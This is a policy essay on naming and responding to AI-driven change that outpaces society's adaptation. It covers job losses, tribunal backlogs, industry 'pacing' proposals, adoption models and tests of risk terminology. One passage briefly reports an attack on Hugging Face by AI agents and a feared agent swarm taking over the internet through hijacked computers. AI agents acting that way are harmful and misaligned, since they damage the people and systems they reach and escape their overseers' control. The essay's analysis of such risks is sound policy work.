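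STPA can include governments as well as machines. Leveson used the theory behind it to study the 2000 contamination of the town water supply in Walkerton, Ontario, and included provincial ministries among the controllers. In case D, the diagram would have a gap, because nobody controls how many employers replace their clerks in a given year. Finding that gap is valuable, but somebody has to commission the analysis, and the analyst can't give a ministry the power to fill the gap.

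### Who should manage it?

There is a strong case for leaving governments to manage fast change. They control retraining, benefits and the number of judges, and they can add up the effects of all developers' models. Voters can also remove a government that decides badly which losses are acceptable.

Anthropic used to promise to keep the risks from its models acceptable whatever its rivals did. In 2026 it replaced this promise with plans it expected to carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry, because the overall risk depends on several developers. GovAI thinks, on balance, that honesty about such constraints is better than commitments companies won't keep. A promise by one developer to prevent mass unemployment would be even harder to keep, since it would depend on every employer as well as every rival.

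The main reason to involve companies is the information they have. Developers can see changes in how AI is used as they happen, while a ministry that waits for unemployment to rise will start late. When Anthropic published its September figures, it argued that AI companies should minimise the gap between what they know and what the public knows, so that society can decide what to do with the information. It urged other developers to publish similar figures using a common method. Anthropic was writing about AI research, but its argument applies at least as well to clerical work.

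Developers already have some of this information, because the code's signatories must tell the AI Office how people use their models and how they expect people to use them. They could also report how much clerical work their systems complete without a person, and how quickly that amount is growing.

There are reasonable objections. Customers may not want a supplier to reveal what they automate, although developers could publish totals. A company that gives half its invoices to AI may keep all its clerks and move them to other tasks, so AI use isn't the same as job losses. Developers might also exaggerate their effects to impress investors or play them down to avoid regulation. If Anthropic has sometimes been slow to notice accelerations in its own research, it may be even slower to notice them among its customers.

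These objections are good reasons to check companies' figures against employment statistics, but not to do without the figures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which argues for rules on frontier AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI's risks depend on both its developers and "the societies that govern it". For fast change, that suggests companies should report their figures and a government should be responsible for managing the risk. Each of the five developers in the earlier example could report that its systems had taken over the work of 500,000 clerks in a year. A ministry could add up the five figures, estimate how many of those clerks would lose their jobs, and compare the result with the 800,000 that the economy can re-employ.

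## Should the response be slower AI, faster adaptation or different incentives?

A labour minister who sees clerks losing jobs faster than they find new ones can slow the losses, help clerks into new work sooner, or change the incentives that lead so many employers to replace clerks at once. Which option sounds most natural depends on how the problem is named. Saying that change is "outpacing" society suggests that someone should slow it down, calling it a "disruption" suggests that people need help to cope, and calling its causes "structural" suggests that governments and companies should coordinate to change the incentives.

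### Do the names imply the remedies?

The names for this risk mostly don't settle which response is best. "Too fast" compares the speed of AI-driven change with the speed of adaptation, and changing either one can help. In case D, clerks would wait less time for new work if the job losses were spread over more years, or if the economy could re-employ more clerks each year. The minister could agree that AI is arriving too fast and still be right to spend her whole budget on adaptation.

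People who use these names don't always choose the matching remedy either. Mark Carney feared sudden losses from the low-carbon transition, but he recommended starting early and following a predictable path, which need not delay the transition's completion.

"Structural" is more closely tied to a remedy, because it implies that punishing one culprit won't be enough. But it doesn't imply that AI companies have to coordinate. A finance minister can change the tribunal's situation by paying for more judges, without asking anything of a developer.

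The link between a risk's name and its remedy is therefore only suggestive and can mislead. In 2026 many people in the AI industry began to call for "pacing" AI, which sounds like a response to fast social change, but most of them were worried about something else.

### What the pacing proposals ask for

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The full text appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

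One argument for slowing AI development starts from the possibility that AI companies are close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may need time to address new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight, but competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

This is an argument about loss of control, and the letter doesn't mention jobs or courts. Anthropic came closer to addressing social adjustment when it endorsed the letter, saying the tools were needed "so society can prepare". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter was too mild, pointing out that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or AI replacing humanity. The phrase could just as easily mean mass unemployment. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity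 was deliberate and wise, because it let people who disagree about the dangers all sign.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly and proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

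AI's growing role in building better AI and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had convinced him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he thought a slowdown made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Now he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

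Amodei lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks, but it isn't one of his two reasons for pacing. He adds briefly that slower progress would allow more time for public deliberation. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comes closer to the social argument. It compares political institutions to Treebeard, J. R. R. Tolkien's wise but slow tree, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

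### The replies, and what has happened since

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His answer is reasonable when the danger comes from one model, because its developer can hold that model back, but it is weaker when the danger comes from a race between companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a race in which any company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

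President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). His administration had taken a more active role earlier in the year. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities.

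ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China is less likely to overtake a slower United States than many people fear, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. It estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies held back each new model for six months, their Chinese rivals would have less to learn from and might fall back by about as much. These are rough estimates, and the argument gets weaker as Chinese developers rely less on imitation.

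On 30 November 2026 the two companies made more specific proposals. In his second essay, Amodei outlined a law with "speed limits" on AI self-improvement, but still called a pause infeasible and undesirable. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Public agencies or licensed outsiders could block a model's training or release.

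Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to make the model harder to steal and improve its alignment. Amodei considers this a substantial sacrifice because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). Smaller experiments are continuing and will make up some of the lost time (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

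Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new run begin. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Evaluators inside the company could settle such questions, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks AI companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

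A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed that of people. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and people become more capable. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That risk is closer to case E, in which people hand decisions to AI until they can't take them back, than to a disobedient model.

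This proposal comes closer than the others to tying AI's progress to what people can handle, but it would limit how capable AI becomes, not how quickly businesses adopt it. As Diario TI notes, the essay also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would verify it, and what would happen to a company that ignored it.

### Would slower research slow the job losses?

Slower AI research would help the clerks in case D only if employers were waiting for better models. One proposal might speed up the clerks' replacement, because it would leave more computing power for serving customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, have an auditor check the figures, and shift some of that power away from making models more capable. In their example, the share used for capabilities research falls from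 64% to 19%, and the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway progress in AI, by a year.

Their plan has a plausible mechanism. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI research needs computing power for experiments, and that a shortage could weaken the feedback loop in which better models produce better research. But customers would have more than two and a half times as much computing power, so running a clerical agent or writing an appeal would probably become cheaper. Mowshowitz expected that a modest shift from capabilities to safety work would increase the spread and sales of AI. He counted this as a benefit, but it might harm the tribunal.

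A delay also differs from a slowdown. If every developer holds each model back for six months, employers start replacing clerks six months later, but they can still finish within four years of starting, and the backlog grows just as large. The delay helps only if the ministry uses it, for example to recruit teachers before the first clerks need retraining. ChinaTalk likewise distinguishes holding models back from pacing, because capabilities keep growing while the public waits.

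### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents an economic model of how fast a society should adopt a powerful technology that might prove harmful. Each of many sectors can choose between an old technology and a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows in advance whether misuse of the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't go back to the old one. The longer there is no disaster, the more confident people become that the new technology is safe.

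The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. The model also has the surprising result that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if its potential damage is large and rises in proportion to its productivity.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A sector can gain 10 this year by adopting the technology now. There is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and everyone will know by next year whether it is. If it is, a sector that has already adopted it will suffer damage of 40 that it can't undo. The expected damage is 8, which is less than 10, so the sector should adopt now. If the technology improves so quickly that the damage would be 80, the expected damage rises to 16. The sector still gives up only this year's gain of 10 by waiting, since it can collect later gains if the technology proves safe, so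 it should wait.

Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too quickly because they ignore damage to others. A rule that treats all sectors alike would help, but generally not enough, because mistakes in some sectors may be far worse or harder to reverse than in others.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite advice by changing the assumption about how people learn of harms. If regulators discover harms only when people use AI in the real world, faster adoption reveals those harms sooner. In the example above, a year's delay would then cost 10 and teach nobody anything. The case for faster adoption is even stronger if adoption is reversible.

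The right assumption depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can reveal that a model is good at hacking, so waiting for the results makes sense, but they could hardly have revealed how many claimants would appeal once appealing became easy. Learning from use doesn't require everyone to use AI at once, though. A government could automate the paperwork in one region and count the appeals, or let one large employer replace its clerks and track what happens to those workers.

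Neither model includes an adaptation backlog. Both are about the danger that a technology turns out to be harmful, whereas the AI in case D works well and its main harm comes from the pace of adoption. Even if people knew exactly how many jobs would go each year and had nothing left to learn by waiting, they could still want employers to adopt the AI slowly, because clerks would need time to find work.

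### Making society better at coping

Another response is to accept that AI will spread and try to reduce the harm it does. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), and define it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability that has spread to a given extent. Slowing AI down is therefore not adaptation in their sense, although it may give people time to adapt.

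In their framework, someone uses AI harmfully, the use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Society can avoid the harmful use, defend against it so that it does no harm, or remedy the damage afterwards. The table shows measures of each kind for one of their examples, election manipulation, and extends the framework to the tribunal and the clerks.

| | Manipulated election | C: flooded tribunal | D: ten million jobs in four years |
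|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Punish people who run campaigns of fake news | Get more benefit decisions right the first time | Help employers move clerks to other work |
| Defend | Help voters recognise fake videos | Decide similar appeals together | Match clerks to vacancies before their jobs end |
| Remedy | Run the election again | Pay benefits to claimants while they wait | Support clerks' incomes |

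The tribunal example shows both the framework's value and a difficulty with it. If better first decisions prevent 60,000 of the 300,000 annual appeals, and hearing similar cases together lets the judges decide 150,000 a year instead of 100,000, the queue will grow by 90,000 a year instead of 200,000. Paying benefits during the wait protects claimants' homes, though the government won't recover all the money from those who lose.

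"Avoid" was meant for harmful uses of AI, and a truthful appeal isn't one. A fee would also reduce the number of appeals, but partly by keeping out people who are owed money. When a use is lawful, a government has to look for its cause, which here may be the government's own mistakes.

Großmann argues that alignment can't replace this kind of work because it doesn't carry over from one level to the next. Even an aligned group of agents might do harm when it interacts with people, institutions and new incentives. Widespread use adds to the problem, because a system that fails once in a million uses (an invented rate) would fail a thousand times in a billion uses.

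He therefore rejects the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's position that AI development should stop until someone solves alignment. He argues that a final solution may never come, and that waiting for one could delay measures society already needs. He would rather monitor AI's effects continuously than certify a model once, and he wants the people who deploy agents to be identifiable and accountable. He also wants resilience to be fair, which matters if AI's benefits go to one group and its harms to another.

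Großmann's evidence that alignment can't be guaranteed includes mathematical results about worst cases, which may have little bearing on ordinary systems. But the case for resilience doesn't depend on those results, because even perfect alignment wouldn't clear the tribunal's backlog. For the same reason, if researchers spent Amodei's extra year or two on alignment while governments did nothing, the tribunal's clerks would be no better prepared.

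Adaptation has limits as well. Judges and teachers take years to train, and retraining workers doesn't by itself create jobs for them. Adaptation can also become an excuse, since a company may prefer a public debate about resilience to one about its own product.

### Changing the incentives

Companies may keep racing even if they would all prefer a slower race. Suppose two developers each choose whether to wait or race, with invented numbers for the benefit each gets. If both wait, each gets 8. If both race, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each developer does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 5, although both would get 8 by waiting. If a government imposes a penalty of 4 for racing, each developer does better by waiting, whatever its rival does.

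Promises can have some of the same effect if others can check them. An article in Lawfare quotes a leading developer's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The article also explains that companies hesitate to make such a deal because competition law forbids many agreements between rivals, and an agreement to delay new products can look like a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that people inside the companies have this worry, and that Anthropic has asked regulators what kinds of safety coordination they would allow.

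*Coordinated Pausing* sets out four arrangements for pausing AI development, from weak to strong. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance on when they would all pause. They could share an auditor and pause if any of their models failed its tests. Or the law could require them to test their models and pause if they found dangerous capabilities. The legal requirement would avoid much of the antitrust risk, because companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private deal.

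The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an encouraging precedent for coordinated restraint. It committed countries to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Each country had a reason to let the others bear the cost. The treaty countered this by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, much like the penalty in the example. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. It also helped that few companies made the chemicals and that these companies could develop substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

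Some of these conditions exist for frontier AI. Few companies can build the most capable models, and they depend on specialised chips from even fewer suppliers. But there is no harmless substitute for a more capable model. Governments also want such models for military reasons, which did not apply to refrigerators.

The comparison is less exact for the clerks, because thousands of employers are involved and replacing a clerk is not harmful in itself. The useful part of the precedent is the timetable. A government could issue permits that let employers replace only as many clerks each year as the economy can re-employ, so that nobody would have to wait for work.

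This would cost less than one might expect. Clerks would start new jobs at the same rate as in the four-year version, because the economy can absorb only a limited number each year. But they would spend 42.5 million person-years doing clerical work instead of waiting for new jobs. Faster replacement would save employers the wages for that work, but the clerks would lose them. The permits would still delay a real gain if AI did the work better, or if cheaper services created new jobs.

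They would also be hard to enforce. An employer could let clerks retire and quietly give their work to AI, leaving fewer jobs for young people looking for their first. Officials would have to decide whether each unfilled job counted as a replacement by AI, and foreign companies without permits could offer the same services for less.

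## How can a name for a risk be tested?

Researchers can test whether a name for a risk is useful, though they can't prove that "structural risk" or any other name is the correct one. They can judge a name by the standards that philosophers and lawyers have set for definitions. They can also check whether different people apply it to the same cases, and whether it changes what an audience believes.

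### Carnap's four criteria

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. One of his examples was "fish", a word people once used for almost any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that leaves whales out. The new concept let them say much more that was true of every fish, though they hadn't discovered that the old usage was false.

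Carnap judged a replacement by four criteria:

- Similarity to existing use: the new concept should apply to most of the cases people already had in mind, although Carnap allowed large differences. The EU's version of "systemic risk" does badly here from a banker's point of view, because it can include a cyberattack that does no damage to the financial system.
- Exactness: there should be clear rules for when the concept applies. One of Karnofsky's conditions for "transformative AI", that AI could do the work behind more than half of the world's wages, is fairly exact. "Hot mess" is not.
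- Fruitfulness: the concept should help people state general truths. "Outpaced adaptation" leads to the prediction that slowing a change down helps only until people can keep up. "Disruption" leads to no such prediction.
- Simplicity: the concept should be as simple as the other criteria allow. The EU's Code of Practice explains "systemic risk" with three essential characteristics and six contributing ones, which is a lot to remember.

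These criteria can conflict. For instance, the details that make "outpaced adaptation" exact also make it less simple. Carnap ranked simplicity last, so he would probably have accepted that trade-off.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication can change the subject. Suppose a minister asks whether AI poses a systemic risk, meaning that public services might fail one after another. An official who answers by listing the models above the EU's computing threshold has used an exact concept but hasn't answered her question. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many things, but some jobs need a special tool. That is a good defence as long as everyone knows which meaning is intended, but with "systemic risk" they often don't, because the technical and everyday terms use the same words.

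### What a legal definition has to do

The right definition also depends on who needs it. LawAI's review of AI terms distinguishes definitions for building a technology, studying its effects on society and regulating it. Even a definition meant for research can influence policy. Murdick and others, cited in the review, found that the definition of "AI research" affects which measures people use to compare countries, and so which country seems to be ahead.

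For regulation, the review adopts six criteria from Jonas Schuett, who has studied legal definitions of AI. It adds a seventh, that people should be able to tell in advance whether a definition will apply. The table illustrates each criterion with a name or definition from this debate.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not overinclusive | It leaves out cases the rule isn't meant for | "Polycrisis" fails, because an ordinary cyberattack can be an ingredient |
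| Not underinclusive | It includes every case the rule is meant for | Google DeepMind's plenty-of-time definition of "structural risk" fails, because it leaves out job losses over four years |
| Precise | It has a clear boundary | "Societal-scale harm" is weak, because nobody has said how many people must suffer |
| Understandable | The people who must follow the rule can grasp it | "Transformative AI" is weak, because most readers thought it meant a much smaller change |
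| Practicable | Officials can apply it with evidence they can get | "Gradual disempowerment" is weak, because people may lose influence without any visible sign |
| Flexible | It still works after the technology changes | The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations is weak, because hundreds of models may soon pass it |
| Clear in advance | A developer can tell beforehand whether the rule will apply | The same threshold does well, because developers can estimate the operations before training |

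The last two rows show why no definition is likely to satisfy every criterion. Because a fixed number doesn't change, developers can know whether they are above or below it, but it also goes out of date.

LawAI calls one common failure "governance misspecification". Lawmakers want to prevent some harm, but the law has to refer to something officials can identify, so they choose a term to stand in for it. The law stops working if that term no longer matches the harm. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one that could perform 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans countries from placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons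 through space without technically putting them in orbit.

A law on fast social change could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it defines "too fast" as the loss of more than a million clerical jobs in a year. If only 800,000 clerks a year can find new work, employers could legally replace 900,000 a year, and the number of clerks waiting for work would grow by 100,000 each year. If the number who can find new work later doubled to 1.6 million a year, the law would forbid some job losses even though all the affected clerks could find new work. A better law would compare the number of jobs lost with the number of clerks who can find new work, although officials would then have to estimate both.

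Lawmakers also have to decide when to write a term's definition into law. This is another case of the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe, since a definition adopted too early is hard to correct.

### Would two people sort a case the same way?

Psychologists call two ways that labels commonly mislead "jingle-jangle fallacies". A jingle is when people use one name for different things, and a jangle is when they use different names for the same thing. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives "privacy" as an example of a jingle, since it can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that a government doesn't spy on its citizens. "Systemic risk" is another jingle. "Structural risk" and Critch and Russell's "diffusion of responsibility" are nearly a jangle, because both can describe the flooded tribunal in case C.

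Slattery and colleagues tried to reduce this confusion by sorting risks from many sources into common categories. They searched the research literature, asked experts for suggestions, and found 74 documents that each proposed a classification of AI risks. They extracted 1,725 risks from these documents, then built two classifications, one for causes and one for types of harm. For each, they started with an existing scheme and changed its categories when risks didn't fit.

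The classification of causes started from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 list of ways an AI system might become dangerous, and its categories took three rounds of revision to become stable. The classification of harms started from a 2022 classification of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had no suitable place for security weaknesses, failures of AI systems, or dangerous competition and weak governance. With categories added for these, the classification of harms has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains.

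Slattery and colleagues could not place all 1,725 risks. They had too little information to identify a cause for 136, and they discarded another 87, mostly because these didn't fit their definition of a risk or were too broad. For example, they found "damage to political and economic institutions" too broad. A name that covers all the effects of fast, society-wide change may likewise be too vague to classify.

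### Where a harm without a culprit ends up

The classification of causes has three fields. "Entity" records whether a human, an AI system or something else caused the harm. "Intent" records whether the harm was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, or not clearly either. "Timing" records whether it happened before or after the AI system was deployed. Each field has an "other" option.

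The tribunal's failure best fits the entity category "other", which includes harms that arise from people and AI systems interacting. It was unintentional and happened after deployment. About 2% of the risks have this combination, compared with 18% that humans cause intentionally after deployment and 14% that AI systems cause unintentionally after deployment.

The database counts descriptions in documents, not events, and several documents may describe the same risk, so the 2% is not the share of AI harms that lack a culprit. The "other" option accounts for 20% of the entries for entity, 30% for intent and 25% for timing, but many of these come from documents that didn't specify a cause. A second coder might reasonably put the tribunal elsewhere, under "human" because claimants decide to appeal, or under "AI" because agents write the appeals. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the choice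 between human and AI causes simplifies harms that arise from both.

None of the three fields (entity, intent and timing) records how fast a harm develops, so the four-year and twenty-year versions of case D would get identical codes. Both would also go into the same subdomain, on inequality and the quality of employment. Speed does appear in the "governance failure" subdomain, which covers rules and oversight that "fail to keep pace with AI development". But those are rules for AI, and a tribunal with too few judges could fail even if AI were very well regulated.

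The database also contains Maham and Küspert's report, the source of "outpaced adaptation". The repository's coders put none of its risks under employment or governance failure. They probably put outpaced adaptation under loss of human agency, as does PromptRiskDB, which uses the same headings.

### How much agreement is enough?

Slattery and colleagues report high agreement, but only about which documents to include. In a trial, two people independently screened the same 23 records and agreed on 21 (91%). Both also checked a tenth of the full documents and agreed on all of them. One person chose the categories for the risks and discussed difficult cases with the team. Nobody has yet formally tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

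A test of this kind has to allow for agreement by luck. Suppose two officials sort 100 descriptions into "structural" and "not structural", and they agree on 80. (The numbers are invented.) If each official calls 80 of the 100 structural, they would agree on about 68 even if they chose at random, because $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. A common measure called Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

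$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Raw agreement of 80% can be much less impressive than it sounds, because two officials could reach it simply by applying a very broad name to almost everything.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports such a test on news coverage. The researchers used a language model to summarise the negative effects of AI described in news articles, and two of them then independently sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories. Their agreement was 0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that allows for chance and has a maximum of 1. However, they had revised the definitions as they went along, so people who had only the finished definitions might agree less.

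The researchers then gave the definitions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to test whether it could do the sorting. It found all 18 of the environmental risks that the researchers had identified, and 95% of the existential ones. It found only 27% of the 22 "structure/power" cases, and more than half of the summaries it gave that label belonged elsewhere. The model's limitations may explain some of these errors, and 22 cases is a small sample. Still, a risk with its own subject matter, such as energy use or human extinction, is probably easier to recognise than one that consists of a relationship between organisations. "Structural risk" in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense would be hard to recognise for the same reason, since doing so requires asking what would happen if a single person or system changed.

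### What the news covers

After testing the model, Allaham and colleagues used it to sort 47,731 negative effects from 16,312 articles, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. "Societal risks" appeared in 50.6% of the articles and made up 31.1% of the effects. "Structure/power" made up 1.0%, compared with 2.1% in the sample that people had sorted by hand, so the model may have undercounted it. Because the model recognised this category poorly, the researchers left it out of their main analysis.

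The researchers counted topics rather than names, so their figures don't show that the public already knows the word "societal" or that "structural" is a specialist's word. An article about layoffs went under societal risks even if its author never used that word. The category also includes election disinformation, fraud and damage to journalism, some of which are plainly misuse. "Structure/power" meant the concentration of power or AI resources in a few companies or governments, so an article about an overwhelmed court would not have belonged there.

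The sample also includes only articles in English, none from Latin America, and few from behind paywalls. The researchers could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted. The study is a reasonable guide to which dangers readers of free English-language news hear about, including economic harm, which appeared in about a quarter of the articles. To learn which names those readers know, someone would have to search the same articles for phrases such as "systemic risk" and check what each writer meant.

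### Does the name change what people believe?

The best-known evidence that a name can matter comes from climate change. In *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011), Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked 2,267 Americans whether the phenomenon was happening, randomly assigning which of the two names the question used. Among Republicans, 60.2% said that "climate change" was real, but only 44.0% said so of "global warming". Among Democrats, the name made almost no difference (86.4% and 86.9%). The gap between the parties was therefore 26.2 points with "climate change" and 42.9 with "global warming".

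Part of this effect may come from the rest of each question's wording rather than from the name. The question about global warming described the world's temperature as "going up", while the other described it as "changing". Someone could consistently believe that temperatures change but doubt that they are rising. The same problem arises with AI, because "transition" and "disempowerment" describe different outcomes. If fewer people believe in disempowerment, the doubters may be disagreeing that it will happen rather than reacting to the word.

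A more alarming name doesn't necessarily make people more concerned. In a 2024 study, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues randomly assigned 5,137 Americans to questions that used one of five climate terms. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" were less familiar than "climate change" and "global warming", and they did not make people more concerned or more willing to support climate policies. The differences between these four terms were mostly small. "Climate justice", the fifth and least familiar term, generally did worst.

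If the same holds for AI, "polycrisis" and "gradual disempowerment" start at a disadvantage with the public, because few people have heard of them. But people may learn an unfamiliar term if journalists and politicians keep using it, and a single survey can't measure that. Climate change was also already familiar and politically divisive when both experiments took place. Fast social change caused by AI is newer, so a name might have more influence on people who haven't yet formed an opinion.

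Experiments by Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) suggest that wording can also affect how people judge AI. The researchers described automated decision-making systems to people under different names, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, the name affected how complex people thought a system was and how they evaluated it. However, both studies tested names for a technology rather than names for a risk.

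To test the names for fast change, researchers could show everyone the same description of case D and vary only the name. They could ask how worried people were, who should act and how. They could then describe the other cases and ask which of them the name covers. The last question matters because a name that raises concern may still mislead. For example, "disruption" would have failed if people who read it were very worried but thought the remedy was to catch hackers.

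Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 50% of people who read one name say they are worried, compared with 55% for another name. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 1,600 people per name for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing five names would require about 8,000 people. Detecting a ten-point difference would require only about 400 people per name.

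### Two proposals about "accident" and "AI risk"

These tests also help assess two earlier proposed names. One is "accident risk", for the danger from unaligned AI. It appeals mainly because it shows newcomers that the disaster could happen without anyone wanting it, which many of them don't expect.

The word "accident" fits existing use poorly, because people don't usually apply it to a knowing act, like the model's in case B. It is also too broad for an engineer, because it covers both misalignment and mistakes, which need different remedies.

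The most heated objection was about whether "accident" excuses careless developers. Krueger and Rohin Shah disagreed about this and argued from examples, but the answer depends on how people react to the word, so an experiment could help to answer it. Researchers could describe the same AI disaster to two groups, call it an "accident" for only one of them, and ask both how much the developer was to blame.

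The other proposal is that nobody should use "AI risk" to mean accidents alone. That narrow use can lead a minister to think that misuse, or a flood of lawful appeals, is someone else's responsibility. The proposal fits ordinary usage, in which "AI risk" suggests any risk from AI. Slattery and colleagues use the phrase this broadly, to mean the possibility of any "unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI.

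The objection to using "AI risk" this broadly is that it can't distinguish between the five test cases, because all of them are AI risks. Researchers who work only on misaligned AI would also lose a short name for their field. That loss is small, because they can say "misalignment risk" instead. A narrow meaning could do more harm, because an official who has been told that "AI risk" means accidents may never ask about the tribunal.
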